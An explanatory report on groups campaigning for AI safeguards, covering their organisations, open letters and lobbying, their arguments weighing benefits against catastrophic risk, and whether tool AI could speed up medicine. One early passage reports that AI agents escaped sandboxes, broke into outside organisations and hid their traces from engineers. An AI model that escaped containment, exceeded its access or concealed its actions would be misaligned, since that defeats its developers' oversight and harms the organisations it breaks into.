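# Campaigning for AI Safeguards That Keep the Benefits and Limit Catastrophic Risk

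## Who campaigns for AI safeguards, and what do they fear and hope for?

Campaigns for AI safeguards try to persuade governments to put binding rules on the most powerful artificial intelligence. Campaigners believe AI could bring large gains in medicine, energy and prosperity but could also cause a catastrophe. Until 2023, the people worried about this risk were mostly academics and staff at a handful of research institutes. By the end of 2026, professional lobbyists, students, parents, street protesters and political committees were working on it, mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. They disagree about how far AI development should go.

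They share a vocabulary. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public often cannot use the models that worry campaigners most. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now heads a lobbying group, writes in Fortune that the most capable and most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing internally (Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, which The National (2026) still described as hypothetical in February 2026. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. This excludes most of what people already dislike about AI, such as scams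 or lost jobs, although several of the groups campaign on those too. A safeguard is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent or limit harm from AI, such as a test before release, an audit by outsiders, legal liability or an off-switch.

### The dangers and the hopes

Campaigners cite four dangers more than any others: weapons misuse, cyberattack, loss of human control and concentration of power.

The standard example of weapons misuse is biological. In May 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, sent journalists a list of ways AI could endanger whole societies. The list included using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. This is a forecast, and experts disagree about how much a model would help an attacker.

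The cyberattack example, by contrast, has already happened. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Carson says the OpenAI attack lasted several days and was the first of its size that AI agents had driven from start to finish.

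Loss of human control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system they have built. Campaigners also cite the Hugging Face breach as an example of this risk, because of what led up to it. By Carson's account, a run of incidents from May to July ended with hundreds of agents working together to get out of their test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, then tried to erase the traces so that OpenAI's engineers would not find out. Carson is an advocate and picks the alarming details, but he draws on two published reports, one by OpenAI and one by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research. He also writes that the episode is no reason to panic. It came nowhere near the lasting loss of control that the term catastrophic risk covers, but it does support the narrower claim that agents can get past the containment their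 developers were relying on.

Some campaigners fear that AI will concentrate power, leaving whoever owns the most capable systems answerable to nobody. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that decisions about AI that could put civilisation at risk "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A teachers' union, an actors' union and a body of Christian leaders were among the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says the declaration opposes a race to replace people in ever more roles, which would concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. To take a small example of such power, METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI let them, on its timetable and within limits it set.

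Campaigners expect AI to bring new medicines, earlier diagnosis, cheaper and cleaner energy, and growth that leaves people better off. Their general statements seldom describe these benefits in detail. The pause letter's signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the rewards of the systems it already has. Humans in Control (2026), a grassroots group, says only that it expects substantial benefits and does not expect companies' voluntary safeguards to be enough for the most serious risks.

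### From open letters to lobbying

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to make the pause public and verifiable. If the labs would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories said they wanted to step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not to halt AI development in general.

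The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab paused. Its list of policies proved more durable: dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Three weeks later, the institute published a paper of policy recommendations. In 2026, lobbyists were still asking Congress for independent audits, which were on the letter's 2023 list.

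On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement. In one sentence, it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The organisers kept it brief on purpose, explaining in a preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

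The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Two months earlier, the pause letter had called for these same companies to stop work. The new sentence contained no specific demands, which may be why the companies' chiefs could sign it, but this also left legislators with nothing to vote on. Campaigners still cite it as an authority. The British group ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the claim that top experts put the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war.

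Turning shared alarm into a bill took a different kind of organisation. In October 2023 Encode Justice, a student group now called Encode AI, joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter on AI licensing that asked for three specific US policies. Late that year Carson and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and in March 2024 they publicly launched it as a policy advocacy non-profit (Carson and Gastfriend (2024), in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*). The new group and its charitable sister, the Center for Responsible Innovation, also wrote letters, but to Congress and about particular budgets and agencies. Ninety technology companies and civil society organisations signed one supporting funding for AI safety work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. More than 45 groups signed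 another, which asked Congress to make that agency's AI Safety Institute permanent. Founders Pledge's *Center for Responsible Innovation*, a recommendation to donors, lists both letters among the two groups' early successes.

Campaign groups spent modest sums at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $1.4 million on advocacy and lobbying in 2024, according to tax data compiled by Impala. That year Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed. ControlAI began by sending unsolicited letters to members of the British Parliament. By the first half of 2025 it had talked to 70 of them, and 31 had agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence, according to Ben and Severin, two organisers who surveyed the outreach groups that volunteers could join. Campaigners also kept publishing open letters. More than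 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence, over four times as many as signed the pause letter.

### How campaigning differs from research and self-regulation

Campaigners try to get someone with authority to act on what researchers learn about how dangerous AI models are and which policies would reduce the danger. Founders Pledge recommended the Center for Responsible Innovation to donors, reasoning that many groups study AI policy but few turn the ideas into proposals a legislator can use, or move fast when a political opening appears. The two roles can overlap, as at the Center for AI Safety, which does both research and advocacy.

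Companies also write safeguards for themselves. In September 2026 two of them went further than before, when Amodei and Altman agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access to their companies, much like an employee's. Carson called this meaningful progress but asked whether oversight of such systems should depend on a voluntary promise at all. Twenty organisations argued in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, dated 16 September and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow, so the government should set mandatory and enforceable standards. A company can drop its own commitment when a competitor pulls ahead, but only legislators can amend a statute that binds them all.

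In the United States, a campaign's legal form determines how political it can be. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and it can do research, public education and limited lobbying, but it cannot support or oppose a candidate. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and do some electoral work, as long as elections are not its main activity, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It cannot coordinate its spending with candidates, and it must disclose its donors, which a 501(c)(4) generally does not have to do.

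Many campaigners therefore run two organisations side by side. The Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* explains that the center, a 501(c)(3), develops policy and educates policymakers, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), argues for specific legislative proposals. Humans in Control has both forms within one group. Its charitable side pays for public education, volunteer training and local chapters, and its other side pays for work aimed at candidates, which the charity could not legally fund. Larger political funding has followed, including a $15 million project to win Republican and conservative support for AI safeguards. The advocacy group Public First Action announced the project in July 2026, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

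### The main organisations

Eleven organisations come up often in this debate. Seven of them signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Secure AI Project, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humans in Control. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed in a personal capacity.

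- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress for rules that protect the public while continuing to foster innovation.
- Encode AI organises high-school and college students around AI risks of all kinds, from deepfakes to catastrophe.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), presses for policies that keep the United States ahead in AI and guard against threats to national security.
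- Secure AI Project promotes legislation to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, much of it in the states.
- The Alliance for Secure AI works mainly through the press and public education.
- The Future of Life Institute has added advertising to its open letters, with a multimillion-dollar campaign in several US states that the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced in February.
- Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, trains volunteers to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election.
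- ControlAI, a non-profit based in Britain, asks lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence; by March 2026 a member of its coalition had proposed an amendment on the subject to a British cybersecurity bill, according to ControlAI (2026).
- PauseAI, a volunteer movement with a separate US organisation, wants a moratorium on advanced AI and drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
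- Stop AI practises civil disobedience. Ben and Severin listed it as active in 2025; its status at the end of 2026 is unclear.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest research groups in the field, now argues for a halt. Its president, Nate Soares, told NPR that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity (Kaste (2025)).

New groups are still forming. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and on 20 October it held rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). One speaker there came from Stop the AI Race, which is a separate group from Stop AI.

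## How do campaigners set the benefits of AI against the danger?

Most of these groups agree that AI could do a great deal of good, but anyone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to want it sooner. Campaigners respond with four arguments. Some argue that the benefits will last only if AI is safe, and others that the benefits and the danger come from different kinds of AI. A third argument is that people will not use a technology they distrust, and a fourth is that the public will see little of the gains unless the law requires companies to share them. One leaflet may use all four, but they rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

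### Benefits that depend on safety

Some campaigners simply name the benefits and the danger in the same sentence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund believes that AI could profoundly benefit the world, "provided that we can develop and deploy it safely". The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote of AI's "incredible promise and severe peril" in *2024 Democratic National Convention*, a statement for that year's convention. In Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition from autumn 2026, online video creators tell their followers that AI could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity, or the last.

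Campaigners argue that advanced AI could bring very large gains, such as new medicines, but that a catastrophe would wipe them out. Safeguards can make a catastrophe less likely while leaving most of the gains in place, they reason, so anyone who wants the gains should want the safeguards too. This argument works only if safeguards reduce the risk and the harm they avert outweighs the benefits they delay. The campaigners' slogans contain no figures for that harm or those benefits.

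"Provided that" is too strong as a description of AI so far, because people already get plenty of use from models that nobody has shown to be safe. The condition makes more sense when applied to all the benefits AI might ever bring, since a catastrophe would cut them off.

This premise is also compatible with almost any policy, and two campaigns that share it ask for quite different things. The Action Fund's priorities include American leadership in chip manufacturing, security for computing power and the prevention of malicious use. Team Human's signatories want a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Action Fund's sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, is to deliver their signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

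### The charge that delay kills

Opponents of safeguards start from the same large benefits and conclude that slowing AI down would cause deaths. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023). He describes AI as a universal problem solver and thinks it could fix many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". People who, like him, want to deliberately speed up technology are known as accelerationists.

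The Center for Humane Technology, which opposes the race to superintelligence, fairly states the argument that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, then anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die, and the biggest risk is going too slowly. Campaigners have to take this argument seriously because they already accept its main premise.

A columnist in Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen by asking whether anyone is seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen's manifesto counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those that haste might cause. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, but he never argues that the risk is small, as his conclusion requires. His charge that delay is murder would also make any regulator who insists on a clinical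 trial before approving a drug guilty of murder.

Campaigners can reply that humanity would still get a delayed cure but could not recover from extinction. This is true, but some patients would die waiting, so the reply succeeds only if the risk of catastrophe is large enough to outweigh their deaths.

The industry's paid campaigns make a milder appeal, to opportunity and growth. In October 2025 the heads of Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, announced an offshoot called Build American AI and promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring and wanted federal rules in place of state ones. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign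 for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). TechNet (2026), an association of technology executives, funds a similar campaign, AI for America, which publicises how AI improves lives and helps the economy grow.

Voters may hear less of this than the budgets suggest. NBC News found that AI-funded groups' early election advertisements focused on immigration, Donald Trump and health care, and left out the AI policies that had led the groups to take sides. Opinion writers make the claim about lost lives more plainly. An article in The Fulcrum cites the deaths that medical failures cause today and concludes that the safest choice is to move "from the brake to the accelerator".

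The federal government has its own version of this argument, in which delay means losing to a rival. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* promises "a new era of human flourishing" if the United States wins the race for dominance in AI.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Fortune columnist first asked who wants to slow AI in medicine, but avoiding the danger may not require slowing it. Many campaigners believe that the benefits will come from tool AI, meaning AI that serves a limited purpose under human direction, and that the danger comes from superintelligence. On this view, a government can prohibit superintelligence while encouraging tool AI.

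*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, compares the benefits and the danger most fully. Its preamble describes two paths. One is a race to replace people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. On the other, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools amplify rather than diminish human potential" and help to create unprecedented health and prosperity.

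The Future of Life Institute brought the participants together and ran the drafting, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (NBC News). The drafters included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. After several workshops, about 90 people met in New Orleans in January to ratify the text. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, and that the guest list is still private. Even the least popular item won approval from 94% of those present, but the attendees who spoke to Nguyen said that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them, so the figure measures agreement within a chosen group. The institute also commissioned a poll of voters, which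 found majority support for the principles.

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests dominate other meetings through their size and funding. The institute had done the opposite in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed its 23 Asilomar principles for beneficial AI. Leaving companies out protected the new text from the charge that they had watered it down, but it also meant that the people who would have to carry out the principles did not help write them.

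There are 33 principles under five themes:

| Theme | Principles |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge (7) | Humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI; people can understand, guide and override it; no superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in; an off-switch; no designs that can self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, starting before development; honest claims about capabilities |
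| Avoiding concentration of power (6) | No AI monopolies; widely shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; products that solve real problems; democratic support for major changes to work and civic life; no irreversible limits on humanity's options |
| Protecting the human experience (7) | No supplanting of family, friendship and faith communities; no exploitation of children's emotional attachment; no stunting of their development; safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content; no AI that poses as a human or a professional; no compulsive use through manipulation |
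| Human agency and liberty (6) | No legal personhood for AI; trustworthy systems free of private or authoritarian interests; freedom of speech, religion and association; rights over personal data; no exploitation of data about users' mental states; systems that strengthen their users' abilities |
| Responsibility and accountability (7) | No using AI to escape liability; legal liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for executives in the gravest cases; independent safety standards; no undue company influence over the rules; a way to find out why an AI caused harm and who is responsible; professional duties for AI that works in fields such as medicine and law |

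Catastrophic risk takes up most of the first theme and a few items elsewhere. Much of the rest concerns children, work, privacy and corporate power, which helps explain the range of people who signed. They include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The campaign groups Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed it, although they disagree about whether to regulate or halt frontier development.

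Some of the support is narrower than it looks. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, did not sign. Early press coverage named it by mistake, and Nguyen later corrected her article to say that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, had signed. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition will need more detail before they can become policy.

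The signatories also disagree about how good AI could be. Joe Allen of the advocacy group Humans First told NBC News that they range from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites". Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, signed a text that promises unprecedented prosperity from AI tools, although in 2023, according to Fortune, she saw no positive use for generative AI.

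The argument from tools depends on three assumptions. Tools must deliver most of the benefits people hope for, which is an empirical question. A regulator must be able to tell a tool from a forbidden system. And improving tools must not lead to superintelligence anyway.

Telling the two apart looks especially hard because many AI products are general models that people use for one job but that can also work alone for days. The drafters partly allowed for this by listing particular abilities to forbid, such as autonomous self-improvement, instead of relying on the word "tool". But these abilities come in degrees too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of the company's code and so speeding up work on its own successors. Legislators would have to decide how much human direction is enough to keep such work from counting as autonomous.

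The most serious objection is that the greatest benefits may require the systems the signatories want to prohibit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has collected the promises behind this objection. Altman suspects that a scientist will one day ask an AI to cure cancer and get a cure a few weeks later, and Hassabis has said that AI might help to cure all diseases within a decade. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would delay those cures, and Andreessen's charge would apply again.

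Campaigners have two answers. Javorsky, a physician, denies that superintelligence would cure cancer in the way its builders describe, and she argued on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. The other answer is to accept some delay. The signatories propose a ban that lifts once its conditions are met, so the cures would come later and more safely. But the proposal does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached the required consensus, so the ban could last indefinitely.

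### Trust and adoption

Another argument for safety rules is that they would get more people to use AI. People who make this argument assume that distrust is holding back useful products, that rules would reduce the distrust, and that the products would then deserve the trust they gained.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Making Healthcare AI Human-Centered through the Requirement of Clinician Input* applies this to medicine. Clinicians tend to avoid systems that give no clear explanation. Many also show algorithm aversion, losing faith in a usually accurate tool after seeing it make a mistake. The federation argues that requiring a role for clinicians in checking and guiding the AI's recommendations would increase both trust and use.

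This is plausible for a hospital tool, because a doctor can refuse to use it and its errors harm the patient. It is less plausible for catastrophic risk. The public took up chatbots widely before any licensing system existed to reassure them. And someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters has no more reason than anyone else to fear that a stranger will use the same model to design a weapon. A danger that falls on everyone will not keep customers away, so companies can grow without dealing with it.

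People who make the trust argument often compare AI with aviation, medicines or nuclear power. Aviation supports their case best. In 1926 Congress brought in federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft, with the support of an industry that doubted it could succeed commercially without them. Flying became both safe and popular. But investigators learned much of what they know from crashes, and an AI catastrophe, unlike a crash, might leave too few people alive to apply the lesson.

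Aviation also provides an example for the other side. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the AI Action Plan, a senator complained that no commercial Concorde had flown in over 20 years and said the country had fallen behind in supersonic flight. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. The ban was only partly to blame, since high running costs also hurt Concorde.

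*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for companies to test chatbots before release, "like drugs", for harms such as increased suicidal thinking. The comparison with medicines suits such harms, since researchers can give a chatbot to a group of users and measure the effects. It is less useful for catastrophic risk, because no trial can measure the rate of an event that has never occurred and, as Amodei has pointed out, a model may behave differently in testing than in use.

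Nuclear power is the hardest case for the trust argument. Few industries face stricter safety rules, yet the rules did not make the public comfortable with it. Andreessen uses it as his standard warning against the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should wait until its developers can show it is safe. He believes people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls that "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He recalls that in 1973 Richard Nixon wanted 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the country did not build them. Defenders of regulation can answer that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to frighten the public, which suggests that one disaster can set a technology back by decades. The history supports both readings. Safety rules do not create trust by themselves, though they may be necessary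 to prevent an accident that destroys it.

### Who gets the gains

Trust may also depend on whether AI companies share their gains. A policy roadmap from the office of Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, warns that if they do not, they "risk undermining public support for their continued growth". Kelly proposes a fund, paid for by the leading companies, to support workers and keep energy and clean water affordable.

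Other campaigners treat sharing as a matter of justice. Ekō, a group that runs online petitions, is seeking a million signatures for the declaration. Its petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, argues that people's collective knowledge and creativity went into AI, and so "it belongs to all of us". Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) adds that AI "should enrich humanity, not wipe us out". The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

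People who make these appeals believe that a few companies will own the most valuable systems, that these companies will keep most of the gains unless the law intervenes, and that the law can spread the gains without preventing them. Andreessen disputes the second claim. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. If AI follows the same pattern, the public will get nearly all the benefit without any new rules.

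The best reply is that Nordhaus measured past innovations, in economies where most people could still earn a wage. Tegmark told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", and cheap goods are little help to someone with no income. But his definition doesn't cover the systems that come before superintelligence, and the old pattern may hold for those for some time.

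Some critics think the dispute over benefits misses the point. The AI Now Institute wants campaigners to stop arguing about progress and make AI a fight about power. An article in Tech Policy Press doubts the benefits more than most campaigners do. It says that even if society dealt with all the risks, AI that follows corporate financial targets "will not realize its promise".

The argument about sharing supports safeguards against catastrophe only indirectly. It leads most naturally to taxes, competition law and protection for workers, and a company could pay generously into Kelly's fund and still release a dangerous model. The argument does help build coalitions. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but only up to a point. She said several unions acting with religious organisations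 and allies from the other party would make the same lawmakers nervous.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei draws on both the campaigners' case and the accelerationists'. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a world that has already dealt with the risks and is using AI to transform biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace and work. He later said he wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to do.

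These benefits come from what Amodei calls powerful AI, not from bounded tools. He describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" because it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asked what a national security adviser should fear if the same imaginary country appeared around 2027. It might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it was peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or disrupt society in other ways by changing the world so fast. Like the Action Fund, he made the benefits conditional. He thought that if people acted decisively, the odds of coming through were good and the world would be hugely better afterward.

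He cannot adopt the declaration's solution, because in his account the same system brings both the benefits and the danger. He therefore needs safeguards that work on powerful AI itself. In January he favoured limited rules for the time being. He warned that regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and binds people who doubt the risks and might turn out to be right. He thought that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone then had. A reader may fairly discount that conclusion because it allowed Anthropic to go on building, although his point about evidence applies to any regulator.

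Eight months later, on 12 September 2026, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. He still promoted the benefits, but said that fully addressing the risks "requires even more prudence", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Trump did not support a slowdown. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and wanted to press ahead to beat China, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the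 AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future*.

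## Can AI deliver medical and energy advances without superintelligence?

Patients would lose little from a ban on superintelligence if tool AI could do most of what AI companies promise from superintelligence. Emilia Javorsky and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute have argued at length that it could. Javorsky, a physician, argues that cancer research lacks other things more than it lacks intelligence. Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, describes the kind of AI he thinks companies should build and the kinds he would restrict. Results from 2026 support their argument in some fields and challenge it in others.

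### What holds up a cure for cancer

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) suggests asking whether a lack of intelligence is holding up progress on any given hard problem and, if so, whether current AI can already supply what is missing. She thinks most of the obstacles to curing cancer are not due to a lack of intelligence, and that current AI can help with those that are.

She cites estimates that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, and she says there are more trained scientists than laboratories can equip. If intelligence were the bottleneck, she reasons, all this should have produced many more cures. Yet she says cancer mortality and the number of new drugs approved have stayed largely flat.

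That overstates the stagnation. The American Cancer Society reported in *Cancer Statistics, 2025* that the US death rate from cancer fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 50 new drugs in 2024, against about two dozen a year in the 2000s. Still, much of the fall in cancer deaths came from people giving up smoking and from earlier detection, which fits her view that progress often depends on something other than brilliance. Oesophageal cancer, which her father had, is closer to her account of stagnation. Roughly 20% of patients survived five years when he was diagnosed in about 2011, and fourteen years later the figure was 21.9%.

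Some of the obstacles are biological. Nobody can write down the rules of a human body as they can the rules of chess or the known laws of physics, so researchers have to measure what it does. In a summary of her essay, Javorsky estimates that simulating one person for a week would take as long as the universe has existed, even on graphics chips covering the Earth. Cancer is especially hard because it differs between patients and between parts of a single tumour. Scientists' standard list of the "hallmarks of cancer" grew from six to more than 14 between 2000 and 2022. Of the treatments that cure mice, 97% fail in people.

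AI can be useful in biology without simulating a body, so the simulation estimate matters less than it might seem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and it learned to do so from examples. Javorsky accepts this, but she told the Center for Humane Technology that AlphaFold's success owed as much to data as to AI. Scientists around the world had spent decades depositing sequences and structures in the shared Protein Data Bank, so the model had matched pairs to learn from.

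Cancer researchers have nothing like it. American hospitals designed their electronic records to maximise billing, and no national collection links patients' tumour genetics to their scans. By her figures, up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so a model trained on the published literature would learn the mistakes too. She would like more projects like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for over 20 years and measured thousands of things about their bodies. Recent headlines about predicting Alzheimer's disease ten years earlier came from ordinary machine learning on that data.

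Clinical trials also limit how fast AI can deliver new drugs, because drugs for slow diseases take longer to test. Javorsky points out that a person exposed to Covid shows symptoms within seven to ten days, whereas researchers testing a cancer drug usually have to follow patients for five or six years. This difference helps explain why the Covid vaccine, often cited as proof that medicine can move fast, took only nine months. Scientists had also been working on its mRNA technology for more than a decade. AI can produce thousands of candidate drugs, but it cannot increase the number of patients available for trials.

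The FDA's rules add to the delay. They date from 1962 and are designed for trials that test one drug against one disease and judge it by its average result. A drug that works very well in 30% of patients may therefore fail its trial and never reach those patients.

Money is another obstacle. Researchers used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin and had validated it by 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Doctors reserve new antibiotics for infections that nothing else will treat, so companies cannot earn much from them. American hospitals earn more by giving more care, whether or not it works. Javorsky worries that AI will make such incentives worse. Some doctors already use AI "scribes" to take notes, and the software has helped to code visits as more expensive than they were.

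She does think a lack of intelligence limits some work, including finding disease targets, designing molecules, predicting whether a compound will be toxic, and reading scans. Specialised AI already helps with all of these. *The Roadmap Forward*, the essay's final part, lists well over a hundred companies and institutions that are building or using such systems. It also sets out ten barriers to progress, of which four concern data, three economics, and three institutions.

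### Would more intelligence remove the obstacles?

Amodei agrees with more of this than Javorsky's talk of "genies" suggests. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists slow experiments, missing data, biological complexity and human institutions as limits on what intelligence can achieve. His forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years takes these limits into account. Unlike Javorsky, he expects AI to weaken them by inventing better measuring tools and drugs effective enough to be tested in smaller, quicker trials.

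Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* responds to the last point by arguing that trials would still matter even if a drug were almost certain to work, because they also teach researchers about the disease and the compound. It argues that timelines will not shorten until someone fixes how trials are run and regulated. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also sides mostly with Javorsky, especially with her objection to "technosolutionism", the habit of treating social problems as engineering ones.

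Other researchers put more weight on what science does not yet know. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, says the constraint on drug development is the difficulty of identifying targets. To identify them, scientists need to predict how human cells respond to anything that might cause disease. That would take both data and people or AI systems able to make sense of it.

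Javorsky says the most valuable technical advance in medicine would be a way to tell that a treatment is working before the disease has run its course, such as a marker in the blood. Such markers could shorten decade-long trials to a few years. But finding one would be a scientific discovery, which a more intelligent researcher might make sooner. Javorsky answers that confirming a marker takes at least one full cycle of the disease in people, and that no amount of intelligence can speed this up.

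Javorsky makes a good case that superintelligence would not cure cancer in a few weeks. But she does not show that specialised tools would be just as fast, and most of the obstacles she describes would slow them too. A delay of even a few years would matter to many patients.

She also compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private markets were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3% of that sum, but the $540 billion pays for data centres that will mostly do work other than building superintelligence, and investors who pulled out of AI would not necessarily put the money into cancer research. Her argument that AI competes with biotechnology for capital is stronger, since venture funding for biotechnology has fallen to a ten-year low while AI companies have raised record sums.

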